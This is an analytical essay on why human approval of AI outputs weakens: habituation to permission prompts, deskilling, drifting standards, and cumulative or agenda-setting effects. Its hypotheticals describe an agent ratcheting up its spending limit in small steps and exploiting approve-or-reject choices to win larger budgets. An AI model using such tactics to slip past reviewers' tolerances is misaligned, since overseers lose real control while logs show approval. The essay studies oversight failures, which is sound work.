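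It isn't clear how strongly the effect applies to someone approving commands. Nearly all of this evidence concerns images, whereas a dangerous command is text that a programmer either understands or doesn't. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and larger shifts when participants learned after each item whether they had been right. Many reviewers never find out, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect at work. But programmers do get some feedback, because they see each approved command run without obvious trouble, which reinforces their sense that danger is rare.

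### Security warnings and clinical alerts

Research on habituation has mostly used security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they saw permission warnings for mobile apps. The participants heeded the warnings much less over time. When a warning's appearance kept changing, they heeded it much more often than when it stayed the same, as habituation predicts. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-day experiment in which people also habituated less to warnings that varied.

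Habituation can start quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. If the message was the same each time, they had little reason to read it again. Permission prompts are riskier because they look the same but contain different commands, so a programmer who stops reading them once they look familiar will miss the changes.

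Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts they get from hospital software, often with good reason, so it is hard to separate habituation from other causes. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test two explanations. One was that clinicians had too much information to process, and the other was that they gradually stopped responding to alerts they had seen many times.

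Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per patient visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept any given one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following months, as it should have if clinicians had slowly become habituated. An earlier study they cite did find such a decline, with responses to alerts about clinical trials falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

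One possible explanation is that the clinicians had already habituated to reminders in general. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications. The acceptance rate for a new reminder in a familiar format would then start low and have little room to fall. Similarly, a programmer who switches to a new AI agent might keep her old habits if its prompts look familiar.

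Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. That counts against a simple fatigue explanation, although annual totals can't show whether a clinician was exhausted at a particular time.

A clinician who dismisses an alert and a programmer who approves a command have both chosen the response that lets them get back to work, though only the programmer is accepting the computer's advice. An observer might wrongly conclude that the clinician trusts computers too little and the programmer trusts them too much. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI would not obviously help with this.

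### One dangerous command in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many of them approve commands by reflex, but the comparison with plans can't establish that. A programmer can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, while a command to run a test gives her little to object to.

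The stronger evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic paid to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when they had seen 50 or more prompts.

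The decline is steep, but it accounts for little of the overall failure. If the testers had kept up their early performance throughout, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with the 86% they actually missed. Most of the problem was present near the start, before anyone could have become tired in that session. The testers may have brought habits from other tools or not expected to see anything dangerous.

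Late in a session, the testers refused the dangerous command 5% of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse any command (3%). By then, they may have barely distinguished it from routine commands. Confirming this would require the same testers' refusal rate for harmless commands at that stage.

The experiment also can't show that any individual became less careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who reads every prompt takes longer to get through 50 of them, so the testers who had seen that many may have included more people who clicked quickly from the beginning. Showing each tester one dangerous command early and another late would help, though the first might make them more careful. It would be better to decide at random whether each tester sees the command early or late, and to keep everyone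 working long enough to reach the later point.

The testers also had little to lose. They were working on somebody else's project in an environment built for the study, so *L* in the checking rule was close to zero and approving everything was arguably rational. A developer with her own files at risk would presumably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too.

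Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it published these figures to justify making automatic approval the default. The low catch rate is still hard to dismiss, because developers at work would miss almost half of such commands even if they caught four times as many as the testers did. An automated check blocked far more of the same commands than the testers did, but the software developer Simon Willison points out that it still let some through.

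### Permissions that remove the prompt

Scrutiny can also fall because users stop the prompts from appearing. A Claude Code user can create a rule that allows a type of command from then on, or bypass permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer) by June 2026, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

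Many of these rules are much broader than they look. About 5% of users had allowed any shell command, and another 43% had allowed whole programming languages such as Python. A programmer who permits every Python command probably wants to run her tests without interruption. But a Python program can also delete files or send them to another computer, so she has in effect allowed the agent to do almost anything.

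Scrutiny can also fall when people replace individual approvals with a standing rule. A programmer might approve fifty Python commands with good reason, then create a rule that allows them all because approving the fifty-first seems pointless. She then stops reviewing Python commands, even if the agent's work changes from running tests to managing a customer database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of "always allow" options, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do unsupervised.

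Standing permissions also make the 97% harder to interpret. If users mostly create rules for safe and tedious commands, the prompts that still appear should be riskier on average, and careful users should reject more of them. But 97% is higher than the 93% approval rate Anthropic gave in an earlier post. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that people check the remaining prompts more carefully.

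*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users whose agents had damaged their files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt might ask to run "setup.py" without showing the script's contents. Reading such a prompt more carefully would hardly help, because *d* is close to zero unless the user also opens the script.

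These reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, since nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that begin with prompts bypassed. This comparison is very rough because the reports cover different users, but it gives no reason to think that people who click through prompts are much safer than those who turn them off.

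Some designers have proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains why such systems could treat careless approvals as preferences and give the agent more freedom. The software practitioners in that study described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

### What experienced users do instead

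People can approve fewer commands one at a time and still pay as much attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

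Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a programmer who watches the agent's progress and tests the finished code may catch more mistakes than one who approves forty commands without reading them. The same reasoning is one argument for reviewing whole plans instead of single actions.

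Higher interruption rates don't necessarily mean more supervision, though. Users who have turned off the prompts can only interrupt a command they dislike, so some of the rise may replace refusals that they would have made at the prompt when they were new. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the agent more than those who gave up after ten, so the difference between the groups may not show how any one person changed.

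Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%. Few of the common reasons clearly involved preventing harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

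How well this strategy works depends on whether the user can undo a mistake. If the agent is rewriting a function badly, she can stop it after a minute and restore the old version, but if it deletes a folder with no backup, the folder may be gone before she has read the command. An experimenter could plant both kinds of mistake in sessions without approval prompts and count how many users intervened in time to prevent the damage.

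## How repeated acceptance changes the reviewer's skill and standards

A programmer who lets an agent run and interrupts it only when something goes wrong has to be able to recognise trouble. She probably learned to do that by writing and repairing code herself. If the agent now does most of that work, she gets less practice, and her ability to supervise the agent may weaken over months, which neither rest nor a redesigned prompt would fix.

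### The skill loop

The usual worry is a feedback loop. A reviewer who accepts more outputs does less of the work unaided. With less practice, she loses skill, or loses confidence in the skill she still has. She then takes longer to check an output and finds fewer errors. Because checking has become less worthwhile, she accepts more outputs without it and gets even less practice.

The checking rule makes the later steps more precise. In the earlier example, 2% of commands were wrong, a missed error took 500 minutes to repair, and a four-minute check was worth making. Suppose that after a year of mostly approving, the programmer takes six minutes to check a command and catches only 40% of errors, down from 60%. Each check now saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 500 = 4 minutes, less than the six it takes. Given how rusty she has become, she is right to stop checking. The error rate above which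 checking saves her time has risen from 1.3% to 3%.

Frequent errors can keep the loop from escalating. If the agent got 5% of commands wrong, the same rusty programmer would save an average of ten minutes with each six-minute check, so she would keep checking and keep some of her skill. The loop should therefore do the most harm with systems that fail too rarely to keep people checking but often enough to need a skilled reviewer. Lost confidence could have the same effect as lost skill, since a programmer who underestimates her chance of finding an error will also stop checking too early.

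Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the core of this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave an operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators learn to control a plant by controlling it and seeing the results. Someone who has only watched for months may have lost that skill, but will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

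Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also thought that practice can't help when a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, since the person told to check them then has an impossible job.

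Someone approving AI outputs sees new work every few minutes and may learn from it, whereas a control-room operator may have nothing to do for hours. But judging a finished answer exercises different abilities from producing one, and it isn't obvious how much of a skill people keep if they only review.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after they had got used to it.

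The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 for a trial that turned it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%) in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

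Other things changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of the unaided cases. They also didn't know how long the doctors had spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether examinations had become more hurried.

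The examinations done with the AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of these, below the 28.4% they had found alone a few months earlier, although the AI is meant to raise detection. Across all examinations, detection fell to 24.0% after the centres introduced it. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill large enough to cancel out the AI's help would explain why both rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

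If the doctors did get worse, they may have searched less actively, since they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's mark might keep waiting when working without the AI. That habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

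In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" describes the change better than "deskilling". A doctor whose AI reliably spots growths might pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding how to treat a growth. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. Sánchez also considers the finding a signal from one study that does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

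A larger trial has since found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table below shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

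| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After statistical adjustment, neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the doctors had apparently neither lost nor gained skill.

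The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five percentage points. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so it may never have changed how they worked. And the measure ignored polyps under 5 mm, the ones a doctor relying on AI would most easily stop noticing. But the Norwegian trial was prospective, lasted much longer and tested each doctor after the AI was removed. Together, the two studies make a large and rapid loss of skill look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggest, but a small or slow loss remains possible.

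### Developers who never learned

Bainbridge's later generation of operators might never acquire the kind of skill that an experienced doctor can lose. The evidence on this comes from a randomised trial. Anthropic recruited 52 software developers, most of them junior, who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

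The developers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging, which is finding and explaining errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers without AI made more mistakes while coding, and Anthropic suspects that fixing those mistakes taught them how to debug.

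Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four developers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the people without AI. Two others, who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have done well for other reasons. Still, the two who questioned the AI differed from the four who delegated everything mainly in the questions they asked afterwards, so a record of accepted code would not distinguish the two groups.

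The trial measured what people had learned about a new tool within the previous hour. It doesn't show that they would have known less a year later, or that established developers lose skills they already have. A company might reasonably decide that nobody needs to remember Trio's details if the AI can supply them. That choice is harder to defend for debugging skills, because a developer who can't see why code fails can't do much to check the AI's code.

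People may also not notice what they haven't learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. Working alone afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This gap is weak evidence of harm, since people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask. But participants' results with the AI consistently overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a reviewer's competence from assisted work would therefore overestimate it, and the reviewer might too.

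### Links measured over months

The evidence for the loop's four links is uneven:

| Link | Best evidence | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| More acceptance means less practice | Mostly assumed, because the AI does the work | Not measured in reviewers |
| Less practice weakens skill | Polish and Norwegian doctors, with conflicting results | Three months to about two years |
| Weaker skill makes checking harder | Inferred from the debugging scores of developers | 75 minutes |
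| Harder checking leads to more acceptance | Inferred from experiments with outputs that are hard to verify | Mostly single sessions |

The GitHub reviewers described earlier accepted more AI-written code over about seven months, but nobody tested whether their skills had changed. There are results for the endoscopists' skill, but no record of how closely they checked the AI's marks. So none of the studies here followed the same people through all four steps.

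*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed more of a practice style associated with AI improved more slowly. The researchers found no such link among users who had competed in elite contests. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, a shift towards that style went with *better* performance without AI. The researchers suggest that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better. But Codeforces doesn't record who used AI, and the elite contests select people who are already good, so the study can't show that AI caused either result.

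*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies have usage records with millions of observations but no measure of what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. A direct test of the loop would randomly assign reviewers either to approve AI work for six months or to do much of the work themselves. It would then compare how many planted errors each group caught and how long each check took.

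### When the standard moves

A reviewer could keep all her skill and still start accepting worse work because her standards have fallen. At Duke University, 63 active researchers judged research ideas in two surveys. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea taken from a published paper. The second survey used new AI-generated ideas but repeated the human idea, so any change in the human idea's score had to come from the person judging it.

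The researchers scored the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. With that increase, an unchanged idea that scored 5.7 in the first survey would pass a funder's approval cutoff of 6 in the second. The rise is somewhat uncertain, however, because it ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points depending on how the analysts treated extreme answers, and it was not always statistically significant. Individual scores also varied a good deal between surveys.

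The study can't show that AI exposure caused the rise, because everyone saw AI-generated ideas and there was no comparison group. The researchers might have become more generous after reading many mediocre AI-generated ideas, but they might also have come to like an idea they half remembered, or learned more about the topic. Another 24 people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). That is slight evidence against a general effect of repeating the survey, but the interval includes the full 0.44-point rise. Randomly assigning some researchers to see only human ideas would have tested the effect of AI.

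The study shows how a moving standard can make an AI system look better than it is. Between the surveys, the experimenters adjusted their AI to select ideas that matched the first round of scores. Its second batch scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the unchanged human idea rose by more than that. Once the experimenters subtracted each person's drift in scoring, they found no reliable improvement. The researchers who scored the ideas gave originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same relative importance in both surveys.

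### Learning the AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) tested whether an AI system causes people's judgements to shift. They briefly showed participants sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. The first group had a slight bias, choosing "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on those answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time.

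New participants then judged each set themselves, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Over the session, the share of sets they called sad *before* seeing the AI's answer rose from about 50% to about 56%. They had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces. Anchoring can't fully explain this, because they had not yet seen the AI's answer to that set. The AI's earlier answers may therefore influence a reviewer's judgement even when she records it before seeing the current one.

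Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no comparable shift, probably in part because those answers were less biased and less consistent. An accurate AI made people's own judgements more accurate. Long exposure to an AI that applies the same preference across many items could therefore teach a reviewer to share that preference. However, Glickman and Sharot's participants learned theirs in a single session, making quick judgements about which they had no strong views. The experiment did not test professional standards built up over years.

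Standards can also become stricter as work improves. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people whether each dot in a long series was blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Warning people about the effect or paying them to be consistent did not stop it.

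By the same process, a programmer whose agent rarely writes a real bug may start to treat clumsy variable names as bugs. She would keep rejecting code at much the same rate as it improved, and some of her corrections would be unnecessary. This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. One difference is that feedback strengthens that effect, and Levari's participants got none. A vague category such as "poor code" is also easier to stretch than a definite one such as "this command deletes the database". A reviewer could plausibly become too fussy about style and too relaxed about rare disasters at the same time.

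### Handing over personal decisions

People also defer to AI in their private lives, where nobody has asked them to check its outputs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential", with the word "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

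Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%. Some users asked the AI what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. The rate for software development was below 1%, but Anthropic screened out purely technical conversations as irrelevant, so this is weak evidence about programmers who approve code without reading it.

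Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. This may only mean that different people were leaving ratings, or that users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about as the AI improved. The researchers also examined each conversation separately and did not follow individual users. The rise is therefore not evidence for the loop's prediction that people become more deferential with practice.

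Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, except when they seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgements or sent the messages it wrote. Ratings for those conversations fell below average, and some users regretted what they had done at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation well, presumably because they hadn't discovered that the belief was false. Thumbs-up ratings can show whether users were pleased, but they are a poor way to find out whether users gave up a judgement they would have wanted to keep.

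This could create a second loop. Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so if users reward an AI for deciding for them, training might teach it to do so more often. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering responses much.

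## Why approving each item does not reveal the cumulative change

Even if a reviewer keeps all her skill, holds her standards steady and checks every output carefully, an AI system's preferences could still decide the overall result. This is because per-item approval only ever has her judge one item at a time.

The reviewer judges each item against a local tolerance, meaning how far that item may be from what she considers right. If every item is within that tolerance, and nobody asks her to approve the cumulative change or its direction, then she has consented to each item without consenting to the overall result.

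The argument depends mainly on the premise about the sum. A manager who approves forty expense claims of $50 while watching the running total has consented to spending $2,000. If she never sees a total, she has consented only to forty payments of $50, and might have stopped at twenty if someone had asked. So a set of approvals can hide a large change even when each approval is correct. How often this happens depends mainly on whether the items shift the total result in the same direction.

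### A 1% lean in 400 valuations

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to value 400 homes, each worth about $250,000, and tells an employee to approve any valuation within 5% of the right figure. The system values every home about $2,500, or 1%, too high. She approves all 400 valuations, and each approval is correct by the bank's standard, but together the valuations are about $1 million too high.

Now suppose a different system makes much larger errors, with a standard deviation of 5% or $12,500 per home, but the errors are independent and average zero. Because many of them cancel, the typical error in the total is only $12,500 × √400, or $250,000. Yet a perfect reviewer would reject about 127 of the 400 valuations for falling outside the tolerance. A bank that compared the two systems by their rejections would choose the first system, which had none, although the error in its total is four times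 as large.

The 1% error is a shared lean, a preference that an AI system applies in the same direction across many items. Its effect on the total grows in proportion to the number of items, while the effect of independent errors grows only with the square root of that number. With 400 homes, a lean of 0.25% changes the total as much as independent errors of 5%. With 10,000 homes, a lean of 0.05% has the same effect as those 5% errors, and it is too small for anyone to see in a single valuation.

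Real systems do seem to have consistent leans, though perhaps less tidy ones. The farming trial's agent had one when nobody told it which side to take. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examined where such leans come from. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty before selling access to them, so Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training on business decisions. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when there was a legitimate reason to. The training also shifted how the model ranked the interests of different stakeholders, rather than making it neutral.

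A company may therefore be unable to remove a model's lean by writing better prompts, and the same lean could affect all of a vendor's customers. But Park used constructed scenarios and could only infer training's effect on the commercial models from their behavior. Some of the rigidity is also deliberate, since a model that gave up its safety rules whenever a manager cited competitive pressure would be worse.

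### Fifty steps of 1%

The change can also build up through a single figure. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company under a weekly spending limit of $10,000, and each week it proposes raising the limit by 1%. The manager approves any change of less than 5% from the current limit. After fifty weeks the limit has risen by about 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64) to about $16,400, though no one ever proposed an increase that large.

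If she had compared each proposal with the original $10,000, she would have refused the fifth, which takes the limit to $10,510. But she compared each one with the last limit she had approved, so her rule puts no ceiling on the total increase. Fifty increases of just under 5% would multiply the limit by more than 11.

The direction of the changes also matters. If the agent had proposed 1% increases and cuts at random, the limit would typically have ended within about 7% of where it began.

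Moving the reference is sometimes correct. If suppliers really are charging 1% more each week, a manager who insists on the original limit will leave the company short of supplies. She needs a reference that stays fixed until somebody decides to change it and gives a reason. Keeping it fixed is harder when it exists only in her head. The researchers who scored the same idea higher the second time had no record of moving their standard, and may not have known that they had.

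### Options the reviewer never sees

In the valuation and spending examples, the reviewer is shown everything that goes wrong. She may not be when the AI has agenda control, the power to decide which options someone considers. Suppose an AI system ranks 200 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top ten. She can reject all ten, but she won't see the applicant it ranked 140th. If she asks for more names, she gets the next ten from the same ranking.

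The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, gives similar examples of a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Bader argues that a signature shows who was accountable, but not who shaped the decision.

Framing can have the same effect without hiding an option. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which users checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether they were up to date. The sources were outdated, but the users had only checked within the answer's framing.

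When a reviewer can only approve or reject, the proposer has power over the outcome even when the reviewer knows exactly what she wants. Suppose a manager thinks a project that currently gets $40,000 should get $60,000, and an AI agent proposes $75,000. Approving leaves the budget $15,000 from her ideal and rejecting leaves it $20,000 away, so she sensibly approves. She would approve anything up to $80,000. An agent biased towards large budgets could get nearly that much without persuading her that it was a good figure, because her only alternative is to keep the budget at $40,000.

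Letting her edit the proposal solves this, since she can type in $60,000. Editing doesn't help the recruiter, who can't add an applicant she has never heard of.

### Who has the right to decide, and who decides

Long before AI agents, the economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly what the boss wants, the boss will usually do better by accepting the subordinate's proposal than by guessing.

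In their model, the boss learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns with probability *e*. The same project suits both of them with probability *α*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his. Suppose *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8, and that a project which suits only the subordinate earns her nothing. On average she gets this share of the best project's profit, before counting the effort of finding out:

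*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.748

If she refused to approve anything she didn't understand, she would get 0.1, so she is right to approve. But although nobody in this model is biased or careless, the subordinate then controls 81% of the decisions, and in about 16% of all cases she approves a project she would have turned down if she had known more.

Anything that lowers *E* gives the subordinate more real authority. Aghion and Tirole's examples include urgent decisions and bosses with too many people to supervise. Similarly, a reviewer who takes on a second AI agent, or has half as much time to check each output, gives up some control without formally agreeing to.

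The comparison fails on one point, because a boss in the model gains something from losing control. A subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects, and Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should overload its managers somewhat for this reason. An AI agent presumably searches just as hard however often its user overrules it, so an organisation that overloads its reviewers loses control without that benefit. According to Heil, the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the theory to AI agents in November 2026 and also cautioned that they aren't subordinates with incentives in the usual sense.

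An approval log records only formal authority. Foss gives the example of three departments that recommend the same investment after using the same AI system. The log would show three approvals of what may be a single evaluation.

### Blame for the person who signed

The same log makes it easy to blame the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

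One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and a misleading reading convinced the operators that too much water was flowing. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Later inquiries found that the plant's managers had for weeks tolerated the faulty pipe behind the accident.

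Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators. The operators were also overriding an automatic system, whereas an employee who approves valuations is accepting the output of one. But in both cases the person acted last and lacked the information that mattered. If the bank discovers that its valuations are $1 million too high, it will see that the employee approved all 400.

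Blaming her would also suggest the wrong remedy. The bank might train her to apply the 5% tolerance more strictly, but she would still approve the same 400 valuations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a related complaint about AI products, which tell users in guidelines and interface messages to double-check outputs but give them almost no way to do so.

Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her article can't show how often the blame is misplaced. Some reviewers deserve the blame. An employee who approved a valuation that was twice the correct figure would have trouble claiming that she had no real authority over it.

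### The argument at the scale of a society

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to economies, cultures and governments. They think these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers to function. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which suggests that the second reason matters.

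If AI replaces people in these roles one at a time, each replacement may be sensible. A firm gives purchasing decisions to an AI system because its rivals have, and a ministry has AI draft legislation because it is quicker. Each system does what its owner asked, but together the replacements make the government less dependent on its citizens and firms less dependent on workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could end up permanently unable to influence the outcome, because politicians would only nominally decide while AI systems supplied the advice, the drafting and the interpretation of the law.

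As with the valuations, no single handover exceeds anyone's tolerance, and no one is asked to approve the total. But the bank would correct its valuations as soon as it found the bias. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people may see what is happening and carry on because any firm or country that holds back loses to those that don't, so better records wouldn't solve the problem.

The extreme outcome also requires much stronger assumptions than the approval argument, which needs only arithmetic to arrive at the bank's $1 million error. AI would have to outcompete people at nearly everything, and losses of influence in the economy, culture and government would have to reinforce one another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is not far-fetched given how fast AI is advancing,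 but it doesn't follow from anything about approvals.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. A company that calculated this from its approval logs would report a figure close to zero, because a person approved every decision.

### Can somebody undo it later?

One objection is that few approvals are final. A manager can lower the spending limit again, and a programmer can rewrite code she accepted last month.

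This works if someone notices the total in time and can easily correct it. Once the bank knows about the 1% lean, it can divide all 400 valuations by 1.01 in a few seconds, but it can't so easily take back loans it has already made against them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders among the actions that call for stricter limits because nobody can undo them. An agent's speed makes this worse. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) notes that agents can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reviews it.

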